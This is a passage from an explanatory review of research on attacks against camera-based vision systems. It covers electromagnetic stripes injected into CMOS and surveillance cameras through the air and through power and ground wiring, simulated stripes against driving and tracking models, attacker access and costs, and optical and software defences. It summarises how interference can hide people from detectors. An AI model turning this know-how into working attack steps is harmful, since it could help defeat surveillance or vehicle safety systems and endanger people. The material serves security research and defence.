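In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported translucent red, green and blue bands that look a little like the stripes from missing rows but have a different cause. When a row is missing, the processor assigns correct measurements to the wrong colours. In the images with these bands, every row stayed in place, but the measurements were probably false.

The researchers produced the bands by varying the strength of a radio wave in a regular rhythm. The bands appeared only within a narrow range of settings, and a faster rhythm gave fewer, wider bands. The opposite would happen if each rise in strength simply brightened the rows the sensor was reading at the time.

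Aliasing, which let Ren and colleagues darken CCD pixels, is one possible explanation for the coloured bands. Suppose the wave rises and falls 99 times while the sensor reads 100 rows. Each row samples the wave at almost the same point in its cycle as the row before, so the brightness goes through one cycle over the 100 rows and makes one wide band. If the wave rises and falls 90 times, the brightness goes through ten cycles and makes ten narrow bands. The colours could arise because neighbouring pixels, which have different colour filters, sample the wave at slightly different moments. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

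To measure the effect on detectors, Zhang and colleagues photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen and labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand. The antenna was about 5 centimetres from the camera's data cable. The table gives recall (the share of real objects found) and average precision (AP).

| Detector | Recall, no attack | Recall, rainbow bands | AP, no attack | AP, rainbow bands |
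|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 51.3% | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% | 55.5% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% | 60.7% | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| YOLO11 | 70.9% | 55.0% | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The four YOLO models lost between 20% and 30% of the objects they had found before. Faster R-CNN lost almost none, although it had been the most vulnerable detector in the GlitchHiker tests. The two attacks may affect it differently, but the scoring probably contributed. In the rainbow tests, only half of Faster R-CNN's boxes were correct even without interference. A detector that reports many doubtful boxes gives a stripe more chances to change at least one, and the GlitchHiker tests counted a single changed box as a success.

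The rainbow bands give an attacker some influence over colour, but Zhang and colleagues did not place a chosen shape in the picture. They list *MagShadow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) among the attacks that inject arbitrary patterns into CCD images, so its results do not show that an attacker can control CMOS images in the same way.

### Simulated stripes on driving scenes

The attacks described so far used real interference on real cameras, so collecting pictures was slow. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), Liao, Yan and colleagues used software to add stripes to existing photographs so that they could cover more driving conditions. Their program swaps the green values in selected rows with red and blue ones. This reproduces the false colours, but the program doesn't shift the rows below, join frames or add noisy dots.

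*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024) photographed 100 images three times each under real interference of increasing strength. Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against these 300 pictures by adding simulated stripes to the same images, in the same numbers and places, and running both sets through 12 detectors. The real and simulated stripes lowered the detectors' scores by similar amounts, with no statistically significant difference. With only 12 detectors, however, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't prove that the simulation is equivalent to real interference.

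They then split 10,000 pictures from American driving videos at random into four groups and used the simulation to add 0, 1 to 6, 7 to 12 or 13 to 20 stripes to the pictures in each group. They ran three driving models on the pictures to detect vehicles and mark the drivable area, the part of the road where the car could safely go. The table gives the models' average drop in score, as a percentage of their score without stripes.

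| Driving scene | Vehicle detection, 1–6 stripes | Vehicle detection, 7–12 stripes | Vehicle detection, 13–20 stripes | Drivable area, 13–20 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% | 13.7% |
| City street | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% | 12.5% |
| Residential | 11.8% | 37.8% | 60.9% | 13.0% |
| Daytime | 13.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% | 13.1% |
| Night | 14.7% | 39.1% | 63.7% | 11.8% |

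In Jiang and colleagues' GlitchHiker tests, a single stripe caused at least one error in about 90% of attacks on object detectors. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, one to six stripes lowered the vehicle-detection score by only 10% to 22%, depending on the type of road. The models and pictures differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues counted one changed object as a success, while Liao and colleagues measured performance over all the vehicles. A stripe can therefore cause an error in nearly every picture and still leave most vehicles detectable.

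The highway results are the most worrying, because cars travel fastest there. Liao and colleagues suggest that busy city streets make models rely on finer details, so they are harder to mislead. Another possible reason for the difference is that many vehicles on a highway are far away and only a few pixel rows tall in the image, so one stripe can cover them. The study doesn't break the results down by vehicle size, which would help to separate the two explanations.

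The drivable-area score fell much less, but it measures how much of the marked area is correct, and a small error in the wrong place can matter. In one example, a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable. In another, most of the usable road disappeared from the model's output. Liao and colleagues don't report how often either error happened, and they tested single pictures, without the planning software, lidar or radar that might keep a car out of the wrong lane.

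### Simulated stripes and tracking over time

A driving system usually tracks objects from frame to frame, so a brief error may not matter, as with the cars that remembered traffic signs. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (April 2026), Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues studied a case in which memory makes the damage last longer.

The researchers attacked five trackers that pass a stored description of each person from one frame to the next. If an attack corrupts that description, the tracker carries the error forward even after the picture returns to normal. A program with full access to each tracker chose up to 20 stripes that would make its descriptions of the same person differ as much as possible between frames. All the stripes were simulated, and the test videos showed pedestrians in public places.

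Bouzidi and colleagues scored the trackers from 0 to 100 on how well they detected people and kept each person's identity consistent. The stripes lowered the score of the oldest tracker, MOTR, by 13 to 16 points and the scores of the other four by 6 to 9 points. The study's most prominent result, a loss of about 30 points, comes from a different attack that digitally changes individual pixels. No electromagnetic attack on a CMOS camera has managed to change individual pixels.

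On one set of videos, MOTR's score for finding people fell only from 49.9 to 47.9, while its score for keeping their identities fell from 70.4 to 39.4. The tracker still detected most of the pedestrians but could no longer match them to their earlier positions. In one example, it had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the stripes appeared. A car that can't make this match may misjudge which way a pedestrian is walking, even if it detects the pedestrian in every frame. But Bouzidi and colleagues didn't test a car's planning software.

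Their main comparison is with clean video rather than randomly placed stripes, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from choosing the stripes carefully. Choosing them also took about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, and a 30-frame-per-second camera delivers 90 new frames in that time. An attacker would have to prepare the stripes in advance for a scene that may look different by the time the camera films it. The colour differences that Jiang and colleagues saw between simulated and real stripes could weaken the attack further.

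## Injection through power and ground wiring

Radiated attacks on CMOS cameras mostly worked within a few centimetres. Interference weakens much less if it travels along a wire that already leads to the camera, and the wire also carries it through the metal case. Researchers have tried injecting interference through the supply wire, which brings in power, and the ground wire, which gives a device the zero level from which it measures voltages. In a building, the ground wires of many devices join behind the sockets.

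Camera makers expect some noise from the power supply, so they fit regulators to hold the supply voltage steady and filters to remove rapid fluctuations, and the injected signal has to get past both.

### How a disturbance passes the regulator

*PowerRadio*, which Yan Jiang, Ji and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, injects a signal into the ground wire. (Yan Jiang, who led this work, is not the Qinhong Jiang who led GlitchHiker.) A regulator controls the difference between the supply and ground voltages. If a disturbance raises a 12-volt supply and a 0-volt ground by 5 volts each, they reach 17 and 5 volts. The difference is still 12 volts, so the regulator has nothing to correct.

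Inside the device, the ground wire often runs beside the wire that carries the measured signal. The two wires and the insulation between them act as a weak capacitor, which lets rapidly changing voltages through, so the disturbance spreads from the ground wire to the signal wire. An equal disturbance on both wires would cancel out, as it would on a camera's data link.

In practice, the disturbance changes the voltages of the signal and ground wires by slightly different amounts. Suppose the signal wire should stay 0.5 volts above ground. At its peak, the disturbance adds 1 volt to the ground wire but only 0.9 volts to the signal wire, so the device measures 0.4 volts. Half a cycle later, the disturbance subtracts the same amounts and the device measures 0.6 volts.

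Yan Jiang and colleagues model how strongly this conversion happens with a factor $k$:

$$k \propto Z_R\,(Z_1 - Z_2) + Z_2\,(Z_L - Z_R)$$

Here $Z_L$ and $Z_R$ are the impedances of the two wires, meaning how strongly they oppose an alternating current, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the impedances of the stray electrical paths around them. The factor is zero if both pairs match. It is also zero if the two mismatches cancel, but impedance changes with frequency, so they are unlikely to cancel over a wide frequency range.

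Perfect matching is unrealistic because components vary slightly in manufacture, age differently and sit in different places on the circuit board. Some amplifiers tolerate the mismatch much better than others. In the researchers' tests, the output of one amplifier changed by 2.9%, while that of another, less able to reject voltages common to both wires, changed by 98.7%. When they measured three points in a sensor circuit during an attack, the analogue output changed but the supply voltage and the digital link did not, which supports their account of where the interference enters.

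Yan Jiang and colleagues argue that signals on the supply wire are easier to stop than those on the ground wire, because they change the voltage that regulators and filters control. The team adds in its *PowerRadio* slides that a high voltage on the supply wire could destroy the target. But *CamPI*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, did inject signals through the power supply, and its supplement reports success on all six cameras tested. Those signals alternated at least roughly 100 times faster than the ones on the ground wire. Regulators generally suppress slow fluctuations better than very fast ones, which may be why the *CamPI* signals got through.

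### How a fast signal becomes a slow stripe

An injected signal can alternate much faster than the camera takes readings and still leave a regular pattern, because of aliasing, the effect that let Ren and colleagues darken CCD pixels. Suppose an analogue-to-digital converter takes 1,000 readings a second and the injected signal alternates 2,003 times a second. The signal completes 2.003 cycles between readings. The two full cycles make no difference, so each reading falls 0.003 of a cycle further along the wave than the last. It takes about 333 readings, or a third of a second, to pass through one whole cycle, so the injected signal appears in the digitised output as a slow wave with 3 cycles a second.

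For a signal of frequency $f$ and a converter that takes $f_s$ readings a second, the apparent frequency is

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - k f_s|$$

where $k$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. In the example, $k$ is 2 and the result is $|2{,}003 - 2{,}000| = 3$. Yan Jiang and colleagues print a different formula, $|2mf - f_s|$, which can't give 3 here for any whole number $m$ and is probably a mistake.

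Because a camera reads its pixels row by row, this slow wave appears in the picture as stripes. Suppose a camera reads 10 million pixels a second in rows of 1,000, or 10,000 rows a second. If the wave has an apparent frequency of 100 cycles a second, each cycle spans 100 rows, so the picture has wide horizontal bands. At 10,000 cycles a second, every row contains one full cycle in the same position, which makes a vertical stripe. At 10,100, each row starts slightly further through the cycle than the row above, so the stripe slants. A small change in the injected frequency can therefore change the direction and spacing of the stripes.

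Slower signals can make stripes without aliasing. In the PowerRadio camera tests, the signal alternated about half a million times a second, while a high-definition camera reads tens of millions of pixels a second, so each cycle spans many neighbouring pixels and makes a stripe.

### A surveillance camera on another socket

Yan Jiang and colleagues tested eight surveillance cameras from five brands, all of which send analogue video along a cable to a recorder. To avoid injecting interference into a live electricity grid, the researchers built a test network from power strips and ran it from a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply. They plugged the attacking equipment and the camera into different sockets with a shared ground.

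An experimenter walked into a room while the interference was on. Yan Jiang and colleagues then ran two models on the recorded frames, Facenet to find the face and the object detector YOLOv8 to find the person. The table gives the share of frames in which each model failed.

| Camera | Facenet failed | YOLOv8 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision, first model | 99.0% | 100% |
| Hikvision, second model | 98.5% | 100% |
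| Dahua | 89.1% | 100% |
| Panasonic | 59.7% | 75.5% |
| Samsung | 88.2% | 100% |
| Sony, first model | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Sony, second model | 98.6% | 100% |
| Sony, third model | 97.4% | 100% |

An alarm that relied on YOLOv8 would have stayed silent on six of the eight cameras. It probably would have gone off on the Panasonic camera, whose noise reduction weakened the stripes, because YOLOv8 still found the person in about a quarter of the frames and a single detection can be enough to set off an alarm. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the person in ten frames in a row would be about 6%.

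The researchers used undisturbed pictures as their baseline, but they don't report how often the models failed on them or how many frames they tested. They also analysed recordings rather than testing a complete alarm system. A guard watching the screen would see the stripes, and a motion detector might still detect the intruder.

#### Distance and household wiring

Yan Jiang and colleagues tested distance by putting 0.5, 5, 10 or 15 metres of wire between the attacking equipment and one of the Hikvision cameras. Facenet failed in 97% or 98% of frames at every length. The team contrasts the 15 metres of wire with the 50 centimetres that an earlier radiated attack on image sensors had reached through air, but the comparison only makes sense for an attacker who can connect to the wiring.

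The signal may also have weakened along the wire even though the failure rate stayed flat. It was more than twice as strong as in the eight-camera test of the same model, so a considerable loss might not have affected the rate. The extra wire was wound up on the back of a panel, whereas house wiring runs through walls and branches off to other rooms and appliances.

The researchers built a model of a household power system to study some of these complications, but they tested it with a microphone instead of a camera. They injected the phrase "Attention, please" through circuit breakers, through wires of three thicknesses, and between sockets laid out as if in the same room, on opposite sides of a wall or in different rooms. They also ran a computer, a fan and other devices on the same network. Speech-recognition software transcribed the phrase correctly every time.

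Circuit breakers respond to excessive current, but the attack relies on voltage, so they did not stop the signal. The same should hold for cameras. The results for appliance noise are harder to apply to cameras, because noise that leaves a spoken phrase intelligible might still disrupt a pattern of stripes in an image, or add to it.

### A signal designed to change the label

The PowerRadio stripes hid a person without being designed for a particular vision model. *CamPI* instead used a simulation to find signals that would make a classifier give the wrong label. It calls the results invisible because nothing appears in the scene, but the stripes can still be visible in the camera's picture.

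According to a summary of *CamPI* on the website Paper Notes, the simulation starts with an ordinary picture and the frequency, strength and phase of a possible signal. It multiplies the frame rate by the number of rows and columns to get the rate at which the camera reads pixels, then uses that rate to calculate the aliased frequency. It adds a wave of this frequency to the pixels in reading order, with the same values for red, green and blue, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 255. It also crops and resizes the pattern to imitate the camera.

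Small changes to the signal change the simulated stripes smoothly, so a white-box attacker can calculate which adjustments will help. The search minimises

$$\|\delta(\theta)\|^2 + c\,\ell_{\text{margin}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the properties of the signal and $\delta(\theta)$ for the change it makes to the picture. The first term keeps that change small. The second, $\ell_{\text{margin}}$, measures how far the correct label's score is ahead of the best wrong label's, and the weight $c$ decides how much this counts. A higher $c$ gives more wrong labels but stronger stripes.

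The search works on one picture at a time, so the attacker needs to know roughly what is in front of the camera when the signal arrives.

#### White-box results in simulation

The *CamPI* supplement reports how often the simulated signal changed the label for seven classifiers. The rate averaged 96.8% and ranged from 90.6% for ResNeXt-101 to 99.8% for VGG-19. The researchers compared their search with three standard methods, which all had lower average rates. PGD, which improves the signal in many small steps, averaged 94.1%, the similar BIM averaged 91.9%, and FGSM, which adjusts the signal only once, averaged 49.8%.

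The supplement describes the improvement as consistent across all models, but its table shows that PGD did slightly better on two of the seven. The largest gain was on ResNeXt-101, where PGD reached only 78.2%. The FGSM result may matter more for judging the danger, because it suggests that even a crudely designed signal can change about half the labels.

Any change of label counted as a success, however similar the two labels were in meaning. The published examples include pictures whose label switches between "analog clock" and "wall clock", an error that would rarely matter in practice. The same success rate would be more alarming if it included only changes such as "sports car" to "balloon".

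#### Black-box and physical results

For the black-box attack, the researchers used differential evolution. This method combines and randomly alters candidate signals and keeps the ones that mislead the classifier most, so it needs only the classifier's outputs. The attack changed 89.7% of labels in simulation when the signal added a pattern of 256 blocks, according to the Paper Notes summary, whose white-box figures agree with the supplement's.

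The summary also reports results for 100 images with a real Hikvision camera. The white-box attack succeeded 98% of the time in simulation and 92% on the camera. The black-box attack succeeded 85% of the time in simulation and 82% on the camera. With only 100 images, chance could explain that 3-point drop. The simulation therefore seems to predict results on the real camera fairly well, at least for this model.

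An attacker who practises on one camera may have to adjust the signal for another, even one of the same model. The supplement lists two units under the same Dahua model number, but the researchers used a different frequency for each and nearly twice the signal strength on one. As in the CCD attacks, the signal must also be exactly synchronised with the camera's rows and frames.

### Which cameras this route could reach

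The strongest evidence is for surveillance cameras that send analogue video, which can contain either CCD or CMOS sensors. The eight cameras in *PowerRadio* include both types. *CamPI* covers two CCD cameras and four CMOS cameras from Hikvision and Dahua ranges with analogue output.

That output makes it hard to tell whether the CMOS sensor itself is vulnerable. This type of camera digitises the picture at the sensor and converts it back to an analogue signal for the cable, and then the recorder digitises it again. Interference could enter before either digitisation. The block patterns in *CamPI* show finer control over a CMOS camera's picture than the stripes from radiated attacks, but the attacker may have gained that control after the picture left the sensor.

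Phones, webcams and network cameras usually send digital video, so their analogue signals travel a much shorter distance, which probably makes them harder to attack. Yan Jiang and colleagues found that some microphones resisted interference better than others, which they attribute partly to short analogue wires. A battery-powered camera also has no connection to a building's ground wiring unless someone plugs it in.

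Neither study tested a camera on a vehicle. The closest experiment in *PowerRadio* used a wheel-speed sensor from an anti-lock braking system, with a motor to turn it and a computer to simulate the car. Interference in the ground connection of the circuit board that read the sensor produced false speed readings, and the simulated car lost control of its speed and left its route. Yan Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach a real car's electronics through its metal chassis, which serves as the ground, but they did not test this.

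## What access each attack requires

An attacker who injects a signal through a building's wiring can stay in another room, while one who scratches a lens has to touch the camera. The table compares what each attack requires. The ranges are the distances researchers tested, and the attacks may work from farther away.

| Attack | Contact with the lens | Line of sight | Tested range | Time near the target | Knowledge | Control over the result | Traces |
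|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sticker | Yes | Not needed | On the lens | One visit | Internals of the vision model or a substitute; how the camera blurs dots | A chosen label, or one kind of object hidden, in some frames | Film on the lens, faint marks in every picture |
| Scratches | Yes, or with its cover | Not needed | On the lens or cover | One visit | Approximate camera settings; outputs of a similar vision model | Objects seem closer or farther in the right light | Damage that looks like wear |
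| Added lens | Directly in front | Not needed | At the camera | One visit | The camera's magnification | Objects seem closer or farther | A visible extra lens |
| Lamp | No | Needed | 0.5 to 2 m | Throughout | None | Part or all of the picture lost | Glare in recordings |
| Steady laser | No | Needed | 0.5 to 2 m | Throughout | None | Part or all of the picture lost | Glare, sometimes permanent damage |
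| Electromagnetic injection, CCD | No | Not needed | Up to 1 m | Throughout, in person or with a hidden device | Type of camera, preferably with a similar one to practise on | From random noise to chosen images | False pictures; the device, if it stays behind |
| Electromagnetic injection, CMOS | No | Not needed | 1.5 to 8 cm; about 30 cm for one camera | Throughout, in person or with a hidden device | Type of camera | Coloured stripes, rarely a chosen error | Stripes that look like a fault; the device, if it stays behind |
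| Injection through wiring | No | Not needed | 15 m of wire | While connected | How the type of camera responds | Stripes, some designed to change a label | Stripes in recordings; equipment at the socket |

He and colleagues call stickers and scratches passive, because the attacker can leave once they are in place. The person who scratched a lens cover may be far away when a headlight triggers an error months later. But that person can't correct a mistake, choose the moment or stop the attack. Someone with a laser can do all three but has to keep the camera in sight.

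The attacks also require different amounts of knowledge. Petit and colleagues blinded their camera without knowing how it worked inside. Köhler and colleagues assume that an attacker has read the camera's technical specifications and practised on another unit. A sticker designer needs a vision model, either the target's own or a substitute. According to *SoK*, the 2026 survey of electromagnetic attacks, disrupting a device generally takes less knowledge and less precise timing than controlling it.

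### In the next lane, at the roadside or in the workshop

Petit and colleagues described three positions from which someone could attack a car's sensors. They assumed an attacker who has little time or money and wants to leave no trace. The attacker might aim to cause a crash, make a self-driving car pull over and stop, or hold up traffic.

The attacker could carry the equipment in a vehicle driving in front of, behind or beside the target. This keeps the distance between the vehicles fairly constant, which gives the attacker time to try more than once. Petit and colleagues expect blinding to work best from this position, because the light source needs careful placement. For a camera facing forward through the windscreen, the attacker would have to be somewhere ahead.

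An attacker could instead fix the equipment to a guard rail or another stationary roadside object. Nobody then has to follow the target, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 metres before the device in about 0.7 seconds. Petit and colleagues suggest spreading several devices along the road, which would lengthen the attack but leave more equipment for someone to find.

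Their third attacker is an "evil mechanic" who has brief access to a car while it is parked or in for maintenance. In their example, the mechanic attaches a jamming device to the car without the driver's knowledge, and the device interferes with other vehicles. The same access would be enough to alter the car's own camera. He et al. assume that their attacker makes the scratches while the car is unattended, for instance during parking, servicing or inspection.

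Access to the lens depends on where the camera is mounted. The C2-270 that Petit and colleagues tested sits inside the windscreen, so putting a sticker on its lens requires getting into the car, as a mechanic or cleaner could. Cameras on the outside of a car are easier to reach.

### Before the camera reaches its owner

Zolfi and colleagues suggest the supply chain as one way to reach the lens. A dishonest worker at a supplier could fit the film before anyone installs the camera, without ever approaching the victim's vehicle, and would have more time and better tools than someone tampering with a parked car.

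The altered camera would have to pass any checks of its picture at the factory. The worker may also not know which customer will receive it, which makes it hard to target one victim. The carmaker may update its vision model after the sale, and a sticker designed for the old version might not work on the new one. Zolfi and colleagues did not test this route.

### A device hidden near the camera

Radio waves don't need a clear view of the lens, so an attacker can hide the transmitter behind the camera or in a bag. Ren and colleagues imagine an insider who leaves a disguised device beside an unattended camera and operates it remotely, which they point out is less obvious than replacing the camera or holding a fake picture in front of it. Their claim that the attack leaves no trace is true only of the camera itself, since the false pictures may remain in a recording and the device stays in place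 until someone collects it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways to get close to a CMOS camera. The attacker could attach a device during a car wash or maintenance and switch it on later, or could walk past the camera carrying the equipment in a backpack or handbag. They tested the first on a dashcam but reported no test of the second.

An attacker walking past with the equipment in a bag would have very little time. If the equipment works at up to 30 centimetres and the attacker walks right past the camera at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking speed, the bag is in range for about 60 centimetres, or 0.43 seconds. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes about 13 frames in that time. This might be enough to spoil a single photograph at a door-entry system, but a surveillance camera would soon have a clear view again.

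### Keeping a laser on a moving lens

Petit and colleagues say aiming is the main difficulty in attacking a camera on a moving car. At a distance of 50 centimetres, their laser beam was about 1.5 millimetres wide, and the C2-270's lens was about 5 millimetres across. A shift of 3.25 millimetres moves a beam centred on the lens completely off the glass, and a bump in the road can easily move a windscreen that far.

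If the lens drifts sideways across a fixed beam at just 1 metre a second, some light reaches it for only 6.5 milliseconds, about a fifth of the time between frames at 30 frames a second.

An attacker aiming by hand has to hold the beam steadier at longer range, even though the beam is wider there. The same slight tremor moves the spot 40 times as far at 20 metres as at half a metre. A beam that spreads like the one in Ritt's example would be about 11 millimetres wide at 20 metres, roughly seven times as wide as the one Petit and colleagues measured, so the extra width makes up for only a small part of the extra movement.

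A much wider beam would be easier to aim, but the laser would have to be far more powerful because less of its light would enter the lens. Petit and colleagues mention military dazzlers with beams up to 12 centimetres wide. If such a beam were evenly bright, a 5-millimetre lens would catch less than 0.2% of its light. A lamp hardly needs aiming, but even less of its light enters the lens.

### Four times the power for twice the distance

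A radio transmitter avoids the aiming problem, but its signal weakens quickly with distance. Köhler and colleagues use the Friis equation to estimate what a longer-range attack would need. Under that equation, doubling the distance in free space requires about four times the power.

Jiang and colleagues reached 30 centimetres with a directional antenna. An attacker with the same antenna would need about 100 times as much power to reach 3 metres and about 1,100 times as much to reach 10 metres. The equation is only a rough guide when the starting distance is so short.

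Jiang and colleagues found that power limited their attack within the first 8 centimetres. Whenever the signal was strong enough to work at a given distance, it affected more than 95% of the images. A stronger transmitter or a more directional antenna should therefore extend the range, as Jiang's and Ren's teams both suggest. But a directional antenna may be hard to hide. Ren and colleagues attacked CCD cameras with waves several metres long, and an antenna that concentrates such waves into a narrow beam usually has to be at least that large.

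More power also brings side effects. Zhang and colleagues list disrupting several targets at once as an advantage for the attacker. Jiang and colleagues say the attacker has to avoid interfering with other nearby electronics, because that could give the attack away. A saboteur may welcome widespread faults, but someone who wants one camera to miss one person would not. *SoK* describes research from the late 1990s on interference of several kilowatts that could disrupt or destroy civilian equipment. An attacker with that much power may knock out the camera rather than make it show a false picture.

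The tests with 15 metres of wire suggest that injection through wiring largely avoids this loss of strength, but the attacker must connect to the same electrical network as the camera. In an office building, a visitor may be able to do this at the nearest socket, but there is no such socket for a camera in a car on the road.

### What forty dollars buys

The materials for several of these attacks are cheap. Li and colleagues made their stickers with ordinary office supplies, and Petit and colleagues used hardware that cost less than $60. Jiang and colleagues built a battery-powered version of their CMOS attack device, less than 15 centimetres long and 6 centimetres wide, for under $40.

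Jiang and colleagues stuck their small $40 device directly to the dashcam, but they measured the 30-centimetre range with laboratory equipment. They also used separate instruments to time the interference. As they describe it, the small device only transmits, so it probably can't control where in the picture a stripe appears.

The attack is cheap but not easy, because the attacker has to reach the camera. Someone who can attach a transmitter to a dashcam could also cover its lens, turn it away or unplug it. The transmitter is useful mainly to an attacker who wants the fault to begin later and look accidental.

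The other prices are also incomplete. The $60 laser and lamp equipment worked on a bench, but Petit and colleagues accept that attacking a moving car might require more hardware. A sticker costs almost nothing to print, but its designer needs a suitable vision model and has to measure how printed dots look through a similar camera. Preparation may be the most expensive part of these attacks, and none of the quoted prices includes it.

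### Use outside laboratories

There appears to be no documented case of anyone maliciously using a designed lens sticker, a deliberate scratch or an added lens to mislead a vision system. Researchers put the coloured films on the Tesla as a demonstration. People do paint over or tape up surveillance cameras, but this blocks the view rather than making the software report something false.

Electromagnetic injection into cameras also seems to have no confirmed malicious use, whether through the air or through wiring. The purple stripes that phone and webcam owners reported were accidental faults. *SoK* reviews research papers on many kinds of electronics, so the rapid growth it describes in "reported and suspected" electromagnetic attacks is not evidence of crimes against cameras.

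Light is the exception, because people have deliberately pointed it at cameras outside laboratories. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, for example, demonstrators aimed laser pointers at surveillance cameras to spoil the recordings and avoid being identified. This required no knowledge of the software behind the cameras. There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone blinding a driver-assistance camera to cause a crash. The damage car lidars have done to phone cameras was accidental, and so, as far as anyone knows, is the effect of emergency lights on detectors.

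The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against the use of some methods than of others. A mechanic who finds a patterned film on a lens has good reason to be suspicious, but a scratch looks like ordinary wear, and a few purple stripes look like the result of a loose cable. An owner who saw either might replace the camera without suspecting an attack.

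## Optical protection and detection of a covered or blinded lens

The owner of a vision system may not notice an attack, because a scratch or a coloured stripe can pass for an ordinary fault. Camera makers can add filters and other optical parts that keep strong light off the sensor. These parts don't protect against a sticker, which lets ordinary light through. The system therefore also needs software that checks for a dirty, covered or blinded lens.

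### Overlapping cameras

Petit and colleagues recommend several cameras with overlapping views, because an attacker then has to blind them all at once. Their laser beam was narrower than a single lens, so it could hit only one camera at a time. The other cameras are already recording when the attack begins, so the protection works without delay. The extra cameras cost money and take up space. All the cameras also need careful calibration, synchronised capture and matching exposure, or their pictures won't line up.

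A wide beam can defeat the protection that extra cameras provide. Petit and colleagues note that a military dazzler with a 12-centimetre beam might hit several cameras at once. Mounting the cameras further apart would help, but a lamp ahead of the car could still reach them all.

A second camera also helps little if the system needs both images to produce a result, as with the stereo camera that He and colleagues misled by putting a scratched cover over one lens.

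### Infrared filters

A near-infrared filter blocks light just beyond the red end of the spectrum, including light from the 850- and 940-nanometre lamps that Petit and colleagues tested. A fixed filter works instantly, but it also blocks light that some cameras use at night. Many security cameras therefore have a removable filter, which an electromagnet moves into place by day and away after dark. In the tests, steady infrared light had a large effect mainly in the dark, when this filter would not be in use. Infrared light that came on suddenly also disrupted the camera in the lit room, where the filter could help.

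Petit and colleagues suggest that the camera could also apply the filter whenever it detects an attack. The filter would then come into use only after the attack had started, and an attacker could flash a light repeatedly to make it switch in and out. They warn that this repeated switching might damage the camera, depending on the quality of the filter.

No infrared filter stops a visible laser, and the most effective light source in their tests was a red one at 650 nanometres. An earlier paper on the pulsed-laser attack, *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (Stein and Stern, 2023), used the same wavelength. The shortest pulses in that paper lasted a millionth of a second, and the 5-milliwatt laser was on so briefly that its average output was 0.6 microwatts. A filter that responds to average brightness would probably never react to it, and a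 mechanical filter can't move within a single pulse.

### Materials that darken in strong light

Photochromic materials, like the lenses of some sunglasses, darken in bright light and stay clear in dim light, so they don't spoil a night-time picture. Petit and colleagues cite vanadium-doped zinc telluride, which can filter wavelengths from 630 to 1,300 nanometres. That range covers their red laser and infrared lamps but not a common green laser at 532 nanometres or most of the light from a white lamp. They did not test the material on a camera or say how quickly it reacts. Ordinary photochromic spectacles take seconds or longer to darken, which would be too slow against a short burst of light.

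Optical limiters are meant for much stronger light. *Experimental Realization of a Reflective Optical Limiter* (2015) explains that conventional passive limiters contain a material that turns opaque when light exceeds a threshold. These limiters need no detector or power supply. However, a limiter that absorbs a powerful beam can melt or peel apart, according to *Ultrathin broadband reflective optical limiter* (2020). Both papers describe limiters that reflect the beam instead. The 2020 design has two active layers, each thinner than the wavelength of the light, and works over a broad range of wavelengths and angles.

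Limiters are better at preventing damage than at preventing dazzling. A pixel saturates at a tiny fraction of the light that damages it, so a limiter that switches just below the damage threshold would still let through enough light to dazzle the camera. If the limiter switched at a much lower level, the sun or an oncoming headlight might trigger it.

### Spreading the laser's light

*Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) describes a thin plate of varying thickness, placed in the lens opening, that is meant to reduce both dazzling and damage. The plate spreads a laser's light over many pixels instead of letting the lens focus it to a sharp point. It is always in place, so it acts without delay, but it also blurs the scene, and a neural network then sharpens the picture. The researchers trained the system on 100,000 images to handle visible lasers at up to a million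 times the saturation level. They report restored images 10.1% better in quality than those from other learned designs.

The network also fills in any area that remains saturated. This may be acceptable in a photograph, but in a car the network could replace a pedestrian with plausible empty road. Peng and colleagues also assume an exposure of a tenth of a second, three times as long as a camera recording 30 frames a second can use, and cover only visible wavelengths. They reviewed other laser protections, including holographic coatings, liquid crystals and shorter exposures, and found none that combined wide wavelength coverage, fast response, stability and good image quality.

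### Would a dirt detector notice a sticker?

Cameras on cars often get dirty, so researchers have trained models to detect the dirt. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) used 5,000 public images from WoodScape, a collection released by the car-parts supplier Valeo. Their models label each part of an image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best model was 94.0% accurate, or 94.5% with a larger network inside it. An earlier method that classified images in small tiles was 87.4% accurate, but on a different and much larger set of images.

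WoodScape's images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split put frames from the same run into both the training and test sets. A model could therefore score well by recognising scenes it had already seen. Beránek and colleagues kept each run within one set, using 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. This makes their result more trustworthy, but with seven or eight frames per run, the test set shows only about 65 different scenes.

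They did not test a lens sticker, but one fits their definition of "transparent" well, because it covers areas where colours change but lines keep their shape, as under a small deposit of dust. The opacity is also similar. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images with simulated lens faults, uses blending values of 0.1 to 0.3 for light to heavy dirt, and the ovals of Zolfi and colleagues had an opacity of 0.4 at the centre. A model that can find dust might therefore mark the ovals too.

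The 94% accuracy is weak evidence that it would. Only about 12% of WoodScape's pixels are transparent, so if the test images have the same mix, a model could misclassify half of those pixels, get everything else right and still score 94%. Beránek and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for the transparent class, and its labels are among the least reliable. They found inconsistencies in about 1,375 images, such as the same scene being labeled transparent in one frame and semi-transparent in another.

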